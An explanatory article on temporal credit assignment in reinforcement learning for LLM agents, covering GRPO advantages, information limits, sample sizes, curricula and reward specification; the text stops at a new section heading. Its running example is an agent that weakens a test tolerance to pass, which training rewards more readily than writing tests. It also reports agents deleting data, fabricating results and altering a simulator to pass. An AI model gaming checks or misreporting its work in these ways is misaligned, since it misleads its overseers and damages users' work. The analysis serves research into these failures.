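# Training AI agents for patience with delayed rewards: credit assignment and unintended strategies

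## What patience means for a trained agent and how reinforcement learning assigns credit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program using numerical rewards. The program acts in an environment, a grader returns rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that preceded high rewards more likely. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists video games, car driving, balloon navigation and circuit design among the applications of reinforcement learning. Since about 2024, developers have also applied it to agents built on large language models, which write messages and run commands to do tasks such as repairing software.

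Some of an agent's work takes effort now and helps only much later. For example, writing tests before changing a program produces no visible progress, and it helps only when a later change breaks something and a test catches it. To train an agent to do such work, developers need an algorithm that connects the late result with the early action. Usually the only reward is a single score at the end of the task, which doesn't show which of a hundred or more actions earned it. A shortcut that the developers would reject can earn the same score, and the algorithm then makes the agent more likely to take that shortcut again.

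### Basic terms

The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and training changes it. In a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and produces text by drawing one token after another. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the policy from the *harness*, the surrounding software that executes the agent's commands and manages its memory. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the starting state to success, failure or time-out.

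An episode consists of *turns*. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a turn for software agents as a cycle in which the model writes a message containing its reasoning and one or more tool calls, and the harness runs the calls and returns the results for the model to read next. The *outcome reward* arrives once, after the last turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) formalizes this by assigning the whole reward to the final token of the agent's last message and zero to every earlier token.

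The *return* from turn *t* is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

Here *r* is the reward at each turn, *T* is the last turn, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If the only reward is a final score *R*, the sum reduces to γ<sup>T−t</sup>*R*, and every turn has the same return when γ = 1.

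A *value function* gives the expected return from a state, averaged over all the ways the policy might continue. Developers can train a second network, the *critic*, to predict it. The *advantage* of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state where the agent took it. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and the policy succeeds 30% of the time from some state but 40% of the time after taking a certain action there, that action has an advantage of 0.10. Nobody can observe an advantage directly, and training algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

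### Patience and persistence

Patience is an agent's willingness to accept a loss or a delay now for a larger result later, such as running a slow, complete test suite before its first edit. It differs from persistence, which is continuing to try when an attempt fails or something blocks it, as when an agent attempts a seventh repair after six have failed. Training on long tasks can easily strengthen both, because an agent that gives up early rarely receives the final reward.

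Long episodes are poor evidence of patience. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number a run contains, and notes that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. It also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. The wait was useless because no reply from Alex could come, although it resembled patience.

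The word "patience" also covers three properties, and a system can have one without the others. The first is in the training objective, where the developers' formula sets how much distant rewards count, chiefly through γ. The second is in conduct, such as whether the agent actually writes the tests early. The third is in the preferences stated in the model's answers, such as preferring 120 dollars in a year to 100 today.

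With γ at 1, a reward 190 turns away counts in full, yet the trained agent may skip the tests because the algorithm never separated their effect from chance. Another agent may write tests under a much lower γ because it learned the habit from the human-written code its developers first trained it on. The answer about the dollars doesn't show whether either agent is patient, because it is text from a conversation and no reward in the software task depended on it. To find out whether training has produced patience, one has to look at what the agent does and then at what in the training caused it.

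### The credit assignment problem

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each action contributed to the return. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, using games such as chess and checkers as his example. The player learns at the end whether it has won, and Minsky wrote that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in Pignatelli and colleagues). He imagined a task with a million decisions and asked whether each could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought that equal shares work only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that machines whose decisions are that independent solve problems poorly. He agreed with Allen Newell, who doubted that a win, loss or draw alone provides enough information for learning in any available time, and who wanted to reinforce subgoals as well.

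Sutton (1984), in the dissertation *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to assign credit among decisions made in sequence. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) explained that conventional prediction methods assign credit using the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome. Sutton's own methods used the difference between successive predictions, a practice now known as bootstrapping, so learning could begin before the outcome arrived.

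The field still has no agreed mathematical definition of credit. Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit assignment as the problem of learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience, and they stress how hard it is to distinguish lucky results from those caused by good decisions. Their simplest example is a small maze-like task in which the agent chooses between two actions at every point, but only the first choice affects whether it reaches the goal. The record of a successful attempt includes the later choices in the same way as the first, even though they had no effect on the outcome.

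*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, defines an action's credit by comparing the action with a stated alternative. Two copies start from the same state, one takes the action and the other takes the alternative, and the same policy finishes both. The credit is the average difference in final reward between them. It depends on the alternative, so "the credit of an action" has no meaning until the alternative is specified. In what follows, an action's contribution is the difference between taking it and not taking it.

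### An agent that maintains software

Suppose an agent maintains a piece of software for 200 turns. An automatic check runs at the end, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if the software passes and 0 if it fails. The software passes in 30% of ordinary episodes.

At turn 10, the agent sometimes writes proper tests for the code it is about to change. This is the patient step because it takes effort and brings no immediate benefit, but it raises the chance of passing from 30% to 40% by exposing faults that the agent can repair in the remaining 190 turns.

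At turn 60 the agent sometimes weakens a check, for example by widening a tolerance so that a wrong result no longer triggers an error. The final check relies partly on the weakened one, so the chance of passing rises from 30% to 45%, even though the software has not improved. The developers would reject this step if they saw and understood it, so it is an *unintended strategy*. Gaining reward in this way is called *reward hacking*.

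The agent also has a harmless habit of ending some messages with a one-line summary, which doesn't change its 30% chance of passing.

The tests therefore add 0.10 to the reward, the weakened check adds 0.15 and the habit adds nothing. The developers would rank the tests first and the weakened check last. Even perfect credit assignment would follow the reward's ranking, not the developers', and the methods in common use are some way from perfect.

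### From a score to a change in behaviour

Most of these methods belong to the *policy-gradient* family. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, a grader scores each episode, and the algorithm estimates an advantage for every action. It then moves the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat{A}_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

averaged over the batch. The symbol π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *h*<sub>t</sub>) stands for the probability that the policy gives to action *a*<sub>t</sub> after the history *h*<sub>t</sub>, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction of change that makes this action more likely in this context. The estimated advantage *Â*<sub>t</sub> sets the sign and size of the push. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, a negative one less likely. The updated policy then produces new episodes and the cycle repeats. Since the probability of a whole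 message is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, an advantage attached to a turn acts on every token the agent wrote in it.

How well this works depends on *Â*<sub>t</sub>. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early chat models, uses a learned critic to supply a baseline for each token. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the critic. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt *i* against the others in its group:

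$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Every token of attempt *i* then gets this same number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts this with a standard value function, which would give different tokens different values.

If three attempts in a group of eight at the maintenance task succeed, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or 0.484. Each successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29, and each failed one has an advantage of (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77. GRPO applies +1.29 to all 200 turns of each successful episode and −0.77 to all 200 turns of each failed one.

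Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same outcome, as the same textbook notes. With one success in eight attempts, that success receives an advantage of +2.65, while with four in eight, each success receives only +1.00. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero, and Liu and colleagues point out that the group then contributes nothing to the update, no matter how many of its steps were correct.

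Large-scale agent training follows the same rule. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system from Alibaba in which a main agent hands parts of its work to sub-agents and periodically summarises its own history. The system selects up to five strands of each episode for training and gives each strand the advantage of the whole episode. Only text that the policy wrote counts as a training target, which includes the decision to run a command but not the command's output.

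### Equal credit for unequal steps

Suppose that one of the three successful episodes contains the tests at turn 10, the weakened check at turn 60 and the summary habit.

| Behaviour | Chance that the final check passes | Contribution to the reward | Advantage in a successful episode | Advantage in a failed episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes proper tests (turn 10) | 40% | +0.10 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
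| Weakens a check (turn 60) | 45% | +0.15 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Adds a summary line | 30% | 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The update reinforces all three, along with everything else the agent did in that episode, using the same advantage, which is the multiplier in the formula. How much an action's probability changes also depends on how likely the action already was, and a long message receives more total reinforcement than a short one because it has more tokens. Neither factor depends on what the action contributed to the result.

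A failed episode likewise penalizes every action in it, good or bad. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. In the maintenance example, the software fails 60% of the time even when the agent takes the patient step of writing proper tests, and after each of those failures the update makes the agent less likely to write them.

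Averaging over many episodes corrects part of this. If the overall success rate stays near 30%, a success in a large group has an advantage of about +1.53 and a failure about −0.65. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average advantage is about +0.22 for the tests, +0.33 for the weakened check and zero for the habit. The updates to the habit therefore cancel out over time, but the weakened check is reinforced about 50% more than the tests. More episodes reduce the noise, which makes the agent learn to weaken checks more reliably, because doing so does raise the reward.

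A developer who watches only the success rate would see it rise in either case. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs of existing agents step by step and found harmful actions in some that had passed their final check. In one, an agent that had run out of disk space cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the grader scored the run as solved. In another, the agent fabricated a result it should have computed. These were evaluation runs, so they do not show that training had produced the behaviour. But if the first run had been in a GRPO group with some failed runs, the deletion would have received the same positive advantage as the other actions in that run.

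Equal credit can still improve agents. Wang and colleagues used it to raise the largest Qwen model's score on NL2RepoBench, a benchmark of building whole software repositories from a description, from about 52.5% to 58.5% in 48 training steps. Liu and colleagues report more mixed results. Their model's score rose from 62.7% to 74.5% on one set of software tasks after standard GRPO training, but fell on two other benchmarks, from 37.2% to 33.6% and from 49.4% to 39.3%. These figures call for some caution because they serve as the baseline for a rival method, and they do not establish that credit assignment caused the declines. Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter episodes and becomes less informative as they lengthen.

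### How long present episodes are

The approximation is cruder when more decisions share one score. The runs that Rahman and colleagues examined averaged 28 steps for repairing real software issues, 33 for tasks in a computer terminal and 10 for bioinformatics analysis, with a maximum of 200. *Interlock* (2026) gives counts for 32,370 completed attempts at long agent tasks, and *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) gives them for 259,200 training episodes in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps.

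| Source | Tasks | Turns per episode | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explore More, Drift Less* | AppWorld | 42.5 on average | 10,979 on average, generated by the agent |
| *Interlock* | Long agent tasks | 27.6 on average; 5% exceed about 51 | 84,293 on average, all recorded text |
| Zhang, on one reported set-up | Software issues (SWE-bench) | about 64 on average | about 131,000, total |
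| Wang and colleagues, on QwenGyre | Whole repositories | hundreds | about 700,000 to 1 million, input and output |

The token columns of different papers measure different things. *FC-SWE* (2026), another project on software agents, counts the tokens the agent generates separately from the total, which includes the task text and everything the tools return. It separately caps interactions at 100. An AppWorld episode looks short beside one from *Interlock* largely because the AppWorld figure leaves out what the agent read.

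Episodes outside training can run much longer. In their study of dependable agents, Wang and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business over more than 20 million tokens of mostly simple decisions. Experiments on better credit assignment have tended to use shorter tasks. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier training methods that branch from the middle of an episode concentrated on tasks of 8 to 25 steps, and success there is weak evidence that the methods would work on episodes ten times as long.

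The maintenance agent's 200 turns are above the averages for ordinary software repair and near the lower end of the range for repository-building runs. At 2,000 to 3,000 tokens per turn, as the SWE-bench and *Interlock* figures imply, the episode would total 400,000 to 600,000 tokens. If the agent wrote as much per turn as the AppWorld agent did, it would have written about 50,000 of those tokens, and GRPO would assign each of them the same advantage, either +1.29 or −0.77.

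## Estimating how much a delayed reward can teach

Before paying for a training run, developers can estimate whether its rewards could distinguish a useful action from a useless one. The estimate depends on how often the agent succeeds, how often it takes the action, and how much the action changes the chance of success. Developers can measure the two frequencies in a few hundred trial episodes. They usually have to guess the size of the effect, but trying a range of guesses can still show that a run is far too small.

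### The information in a pass or a fail

Information theory measures how much an observer can learn from a result by how uncertain the result was beforehand. If an agent passes with probability *p*, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.88 bits at 30% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Naming one turn out of 200 takes log<sub>2</sub> 200, or 7.6 bits. Even if every bit helped to identify the one turn that mattered, training would need at least 9 episodes at 30% success and 95 at 1%.

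Real training needs far more, because most of the information in a result is about things other than the behavior being learned. Suppose the maintenance agent writes proper tests in half of its episodes. It passes 35% of the time, so each result provides 0.93 bits of information. Only 0.008 of those bits are about whether it wrote proper tests (the *mutual information* between writing tests and passing). The rest reflect everything else that went right or wrong in 200 turns. By the same calculation, a result provides 0.017 bits about a weakened check, roughly twice as much.

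In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared such rewards with ordinary language-model training. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text and then sees the right answer, so it can learn something from every token. Ord estimated that it can learn at most about 16 bits per token early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. A reasoning model might write over 10,000 tokens before receiving a single pass or fail. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, Ord guessed that an agent would write about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. The maintenance agent writes about 50,000 tokens per episode, which puts it between these two cases. Each episode contains about 500,000 tokens in total and yields 0.88 bits. Pretraining on 500,000 tokens at 3 bits each would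 offer about 1.7 million times as much information.

A low success rate adds to the difficulty of long episodes by reducing the information in each result. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000. Supervised training shows the model that token, which provides 16.6 bits. A pass/fail reward provides only about 0.0002 bits on average, since the model nearly always fails and another failure rules out very little. Scaling laws for language models suggest that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation. If so, a model that starts with very rare successes would get almost no information from the reward for most of its training. Pass/fail training therefore works best on tasks that the model can already do fairly often.

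### What the bit count leaves out

The number of bits per episode sets an upper limit on learning. As Ord pointed out in the essay for Oxford AIGI, it doesn't measure how much of the available information a model absorbs or how useful that information is. For example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board contains many bits that hardly anyone needs, while whether the agent succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its teaching narrow skills in depth, with little breadth. DeepMind's game-playing agents were an early example, since training an agent on one Atari game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another.

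A pretrained model may also need very few bits. If it can already do two things and training only has to make one of them more common, one reliable bit would be enough to select it. This helps explain how the QwenGyre run could raise a large model's score in 48 training steps. The same applies to unintended strategies. For example, a model pretrained on a lot of code can already widen a tolerance, so training doesn't have to teach it how.

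Developers can increase the amount of information a reward can carry by scoring partial success. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, although Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Rewarding intermediate steps also adds information but introduces other risks. The error messages and test output in an episode contain information too, but the training update uses them only indirectly, through what the agent wrote after reading them.

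Ord has separately argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this figure rests on slopes read from a few points, on charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. It also cites an experiment in which another training recipe had more than twice GRPO's slope on comparable benchmarks, though at much smaller scales. The dispute is about returns to computation and doesn't change the bits per episode, but it suggests that two algorithms can learn at very different speeds from rewards with the same information limit.

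Forecasters have used the *horizon length hypothesis*, which holds that training requirements grow with the time an agent must act before it receives useful feedback. The essay *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* finds the empirical evidence inconclusive. It also warns that skills carried over from other training or easier tasks can reduce these requirements so much that a naive calculation will be misleading.

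### How many episodes reveal an effect

A sample-size calculation is more useful for planning than a bit count, because it starts from the effect of a particular action. Imagine two groups of episodes that differ only in whether the agent took the action. If the chance of passing is *p*<sub>0</sub> without it and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it, each group needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

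episodes. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that a useless action would appear to have an effect in one comparison out of twenty. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the comparison would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

| Behaviour | Chance of passing, without and with | Episodes needed in each group | Tokens in both groups, at 500,000 per episode |
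|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens a check | 30% and 45% | 160 | 160 million |
| Writes proper tests | 30% and 40% | 353 | 353 million |
| Any action worth one point | 30% and 31% | about 33,000 | about 33 billion |

The formula divides by the square of the difference, so an effect a tenth as large needs nearly a hundred times as many episodes. Many good engineering habits could plausibly make a difference of a point or less on any one task. Detecting one such habit would take over 66,000 episodes, about a quarter of the number that *Explore More, Drift Less* collected in the much shorter AppWorld tasks.

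The table also shows that the unintended strategy is easier to learn than the patient one. With 160 episodes in each group, the comparison would detect the effect of weakening the check 80% of the time, but the effect of writing tests only 47% of the time. A developer with a limited budget can therefore get an agent that has learned to weaken checks but not to write tests. This happens because the shortcut has a larger effect on the reward. A patient step with a larger effect than any available shortcut would be easier to learn.

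The number of episodes needed also depends on how often the agent takes the action. If it writes tests in half of its episodes, about 706 episodes are enough. If it writes them in only 5%, it needs about 3,900, of which about 200 contain tests. Even a valuable action produces no evidence if the policy never takes it.

These figures indicate roughly how much experience it takes before a consistent effect outweighs luck. They do not describe how training proceeds, because GRPO updates the policy after every batch, whether or not the result is significant, and small consistent effects accumulate over many batches.

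Comparing the two groups also assumes they are otherwise alike, but in ordinary episodes they may not be. An agent might write tests mostly for easy tasks, which would make the tests look more useful than they are. Comparing attempts at the same task removes some of this bias, and returning to the same point in an episode removes more, though some tasks, such as negotiating with a real customer, can't be replayed.

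### Accidental reinforcement

An action with no effect on the reward can still become more common. Suppose eight episodes in a batch contain the agent's habitual one-line summary. Each has the usual 30% chance of passing, so in about one batch out of five, four or more will pass by luck. Adding the summary then gets an average advantage of at least +0.44, twice the long-run average of +0.22 for writing tests.

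Such pushes cancel out on average, but the policy doesn't return to where it began. Each update starts from the policy left by the previous one, so a harmless habit can become more or less common by chance, much as a gene can become common in a small population without helping its carriers. An agent has many habits that could drift this way. If a researcher tested 100 useless ones at the 5% level, about five would appear to affect success, and two or three of those would appear to help.

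More data removes an accidental correlation when the episodes are new and the agent still adds the summary in some and omits it in others. Larger batches work better than a longer run of small ones, because they make each update less random, while a longer run gives the habit more time to drift randomly. Once the agent adds the summary in nearly every episode, new episodes provide almost no examples without it for comparison. Repeated updates on the same episodes don't help, since they reinforce the same accidental correlation.

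Some harmless habits persist no matter how much data the model is trained on, because its parameters link them to useful habits. If the human-written code in pretraining came from careful engineers who wrote both tests and summaries, an update that makes the model more likely to write tests may also make it more likely to write summaries. Summaries then become more common because the tests earn reward, and the tests will have the same effect in new episodes.

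In a Sudoku experiment in *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), agents trained with GRPO gradually came to take more turns than the shortest solution required, while agents trained with the paper's alternative method stayed close to the minimum. Giving every move in a solved puzzle equal credit could have accidentally reinforced unnecessary moves, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the two methods also used different settings for sampling tokens during training.

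### When success is rare

The sample sizes above assume a 30% success rate. If the agent instead passes 1% of the time and tests raise this by the same proportion, to 1.33%, each group needs about 16,000 episodes instead of 353. Success rates tend to fall towards such levels as tasks get longer, and *H1* (Motwani, Ivanova et al., 2025) models how quickly this weakens training.

Their model describes a task of *H* steps in which every step must be correct. The chance of getting step *j* right, given that all earlier steps were right, is *q*<sub>j</sub>. It has two factors. One is the skill of solving a single problem of this kind, and the other is the reliability with which the model carries earlier results this far along the chain. The chance of completing the task is the product

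$$s_H = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_H$$

and the agent receives a reward of 1 only if it completes all *H* steps. Each update has an average direction, which is the signal, and a random scatter around it, which is the noise. Motwani and colleagues show that for long tasks the ratio of the two, with both measured as squares, grows in proportion to *N s*<sub>H</sub>, where *N* is the number of episodes in the batch. A failed episode earns 0 whichever step went wrong, so the update depends on the rare successes to distinguish good steps from bad.

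If each step has a 90% chance of being right, the agent completes 35% of 10-step tasks, 0.5% of 50-step tasks and fewer than one in a billion 200-step tasks. The batch needed to keep the signal as clear as it was at 10 steps grows exponentially with task length, to about 68 times the 10-step size at 50 steps and about 500 million times at 200. Even a noise-free update would achieve less on longer tasks, because its expected improvement shrinks roughly with the square of the success rate.

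The h1 method addresses this with a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks that starts short and grows. The agent trains on one step until it can do it reliably, then on two, and so on. By the time it reaches step *k*, it usually gets the earlier steps right, so the reward mostly reflects the new one. To complete 200 steps half the time, the agent must get each step right about 99.65% of the time. Under the model's assumptions, the batch needed to reach this reliability grows only in proportion to *H*. Rewarding every correct step gives the same improvement in the theory, but it requires a grader for each step.

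Motwani and colleagues tested the idea by chaining school-level arithmetic problems, so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, and rewarded only the final answer. The curriculum had five stages of 200 training steps each. The other training methods in the table used the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
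|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Five-problem chains only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| Equal mix of all lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Training only on the longest chains made the model worse at them, while the curriculum nearly tripled its accuracy. Each stage also prepared the model for the next. After training on chains of up to three problems, it solved 15.6% of four-problem chains, up from 6.7%, even though it had not yet trained on chains that long. The authors also report gains for a Llama model and a larger Qwen model.

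The theory accounts for only some of these results. It predicts that learning should be about *H* times slower with an equal mix of lengths than with a curriculum, but the model trained on the mix did far worse than the untrained model. The untrained model's accuracy on two problems was also well below the 68.5% expected if it solved each one independently with 82.8% accuracy. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that long chains need skills, such as keeping track of earlier results, that single problems don't teach. After the full curriculum, the model still failed nine out of ten five-problem chains.

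Other work supports the point about rare success. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025), a small model learning to sort words into categories received a reward only for an exact match, and its reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. When a second model received partial reward for near misses, its reward rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two scales differ, so these numbers don't measure how much more the second model knew, but they do show that only the graded reward produced learning. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related worst-case limit. If the starting model does little better than random guessing, any training method that uses only outcome rewards may need exponentially many of them to improve it much.

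The exponential formula needs care when applied to software agents, because a single error is fatal in the h1 model, whereas an agent that breaks a program can often repair it. The maintenance agent passes 30% of the time after 200 turns. If every turn had to be right, each would need to be 99.4% reliable. It is more likely that the agent makes mistakes and recovers. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, so the formula should use that number rather than the number of turns in the record.

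A curriculum can also discourage patience. If the maintenance agent's training begins with 20-turn tasks, early tests have little time to prove useful, and the agent may learn to skip them before it reaches the longer tasks where they matter. Weakening a check could increase the reward at any task length. Developers who use a curriculum to make success more frequent should therefore measure the patient behaviour at each stage, as well as the success rate.

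### Longer action sequences with the same decisions

Long tasks are usually harder in several ways, so comparing them with short tasks seldom shows the effect of length alone. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed tasks to isolate that effect in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Across versions of each task, they changed only the number of actions needed for success and kept the decision rules and structure of reasoning the same.

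Longer action sequences alone made training severely unstable. The paper attributes this to exploration, because a longer sequence gives the agent more chances to go wrong before it finds a reward, and to credit assignment, because a success gives less information about any one action. It then tests ways to shorten the sequence without making the decisions easier. One method gave the agent *macro actions*, which bundle several steps into one, and another divided the goal into subgoals. Both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

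*Agentic ESOpt* also used Sudoku puzzles that needed at least 5, 10 or 15 moves. As the minimum rose, the average reward fell substantially, and so did the differences between rewards, which are the only thing GRPO can learn from.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports results for an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model on workflow tasks of different lengths. The researchers gave the model a correct history and asked for the next action, then let it attempt whole tasks alone.

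| Required steps | Next action correct, given a correct history | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 36.9% | 0% |
| 16 | 35.9% | 0% |

The model's accuracy at a single step fell by less than seven points between the shortest and longest tasks, but the number of tasks it completed successfully fell to zero. Outcome-only training on the 8-step tasks would have begun with no successes to reinforce, even though the model chose more than a third of individual actions correctly. Unlike Kim and colleagues, these researchers did not isolate the effect of length, because longer workflows also gave the model more accumulated material to handle.

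The two studies differ on whether training on short tasks carries over to long ones. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, agents trained on shortened tasks often managed the longer versions without further training. In the workflow study, after supervised training on 4-step tasks, the model completed 100% of those tasks but only 25% of 8-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Its accuracy on steps beyond the fourth was 68.8% in the 8-step tasks. At that rate, it would get four such steps in a row right about 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%. One difference is that Kim and colleagues kept the decisions the same as the tasks grew. Developers who use short tasks to save computation should check that the longer task repeats the same decisions.

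### What the developers learn

A training run gives the algorithm much more information than it gives the developers. The update pairs the full text of every episode with its reward, while the developers usually watch a graph of the success rate. The graph shows a few numbers per batch, none of which identifies the behaviour that caused a change.

Suppose the maintenance agent's success rate rises from 30% to 40%. The agent may have learned to write tests in every episode, or to weaken a check in two-thirds of them. Both would produce the same graph, and collecting more episodes would only make the 40% estimate more precise.

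Small changes may not be visible on the graph. On a validation set of 200 tasks, a success rate near 35% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, so a real gain of one point would be indistinguishable from noise. Training may still reinforce the behaviour behind that gain, because the updates accumulate over many more episodes than the developers use for validation.

Reading episodes helps, but finding rare behaviour requires reading many of them. If the agent weakens a check in 1% of episodes, a developer must read about 300 randomly chosen episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Each episode has 200 turns, and the developer must also recognise that a widened tolerance is a problem. Over 10,000 training episodes, the algorithm would process about 100 such cases and, on average, give them a positive advantage.

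Choosing which version of the model to keep adds another round of selection. Motwani and colleagues evaluated their model every 50 steps and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, which is common practice and suits arithmetic problems with definite answers. If the maintenance agent's validation tasks used the same flawed final check as its training tasks, this rule would favour the version that weakened the most checks.

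### How much the developers must specify

All the calculations so far are about how much information an agent gets about what earns reward. More episodes scored by the same grader provide no information about whether that reward matches what the developers want.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about those wishes a reward function must contain to be safe. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only the outcome, regardless of how the agent brought it about. In their setup, the designers supply a fixed reward function before the agent learns about its environment. They assume an extremely capable agent that knows its environment and chooses whatever policy maximizes that function.

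Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the number of bits:

$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}} \; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger) \,\|\, \text{Bern}(\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2)\right)$$

The left side is the information that the agent's reward function, *r̂*, contains about the designers' true preferences, *r*\*. On the right, *V*<sup>†</sup> is the threshold below which a result counts as a catastrophe. The symbols *V̄* and *σ̄* are the mean and standard deviation of the true value when the agent maximizes the best available reward function containing no information about the designers' preferences. The function *d*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far apart two probabilities are, and grows when safe outcomes are rare among those a capable agent might aim for. The term *p*<sub>att</sub> is the highest chance, across all outcomes and averaged over possible environments,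 that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome.

The fraction 1/*p*<sub>att</sub> enters because the reward function has to rank alternatives in case the first safe outcome it names turns out to be impossible. On average, the agent works through about 1/*p*<sub>att</sub> outcomes before it finds one it can reach. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.001 for *V̄* + *σ̄*/2, and a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any given outcome, the limit is about 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes. With a one-in-a-billion chance, it is about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome could take terabytes and the list of alternatives might run to millions or billions. The limit therefore depends heavily on how rare and how hard to reach one assumes safe outcomes are.

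Their example resembles the maintenance agent at a larger scale. An agent manages the software of an electricity grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and the results of periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. The designers could add a rule against either step once they knew of it, but the authors worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

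The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about similar ones. Real reward models generalize. The paper extends the proof to groups of outcomes that share a value and argues that the required information stays large, but it leaves more realistic forms of generalization to future work. It also leaves open whether the result applies to models whose parameters are fixed after training, which need not maximize anything when they act. Most agents in use are models of this kind.

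One remedy in the paper is to limit how far the agent optimizes, either by keeping its policy close to the original model's or by stopping training early. The paper proves that some degree of restraint, combined with a suitable reward function, can improve on having no capable agent. The proof shows that a good stopping point can exist but not how to find it. Stopping the maintenance agent's training early would not necessarily help, because the effect of the weakened check can be distinguished from chance in fewer than half as many episodes as the effect of the tests. A run short enough to keep the agent from learning the shortcut would probably also be too short to teach it the tests. The other remedy is to keep updating the reward function as the designers observe what the agent does, so that they can add information about what they want during training instead of having to provide it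 all at the start.

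## Choosing the discount factor and the length of an episode

The discount factor γ and the length of an episode determine which consequences of an action can affect training. A poor choice of either can cause training to reward an unintended strategy, even when the grader measures exactly what the developers want.

### How far ahead rewards count

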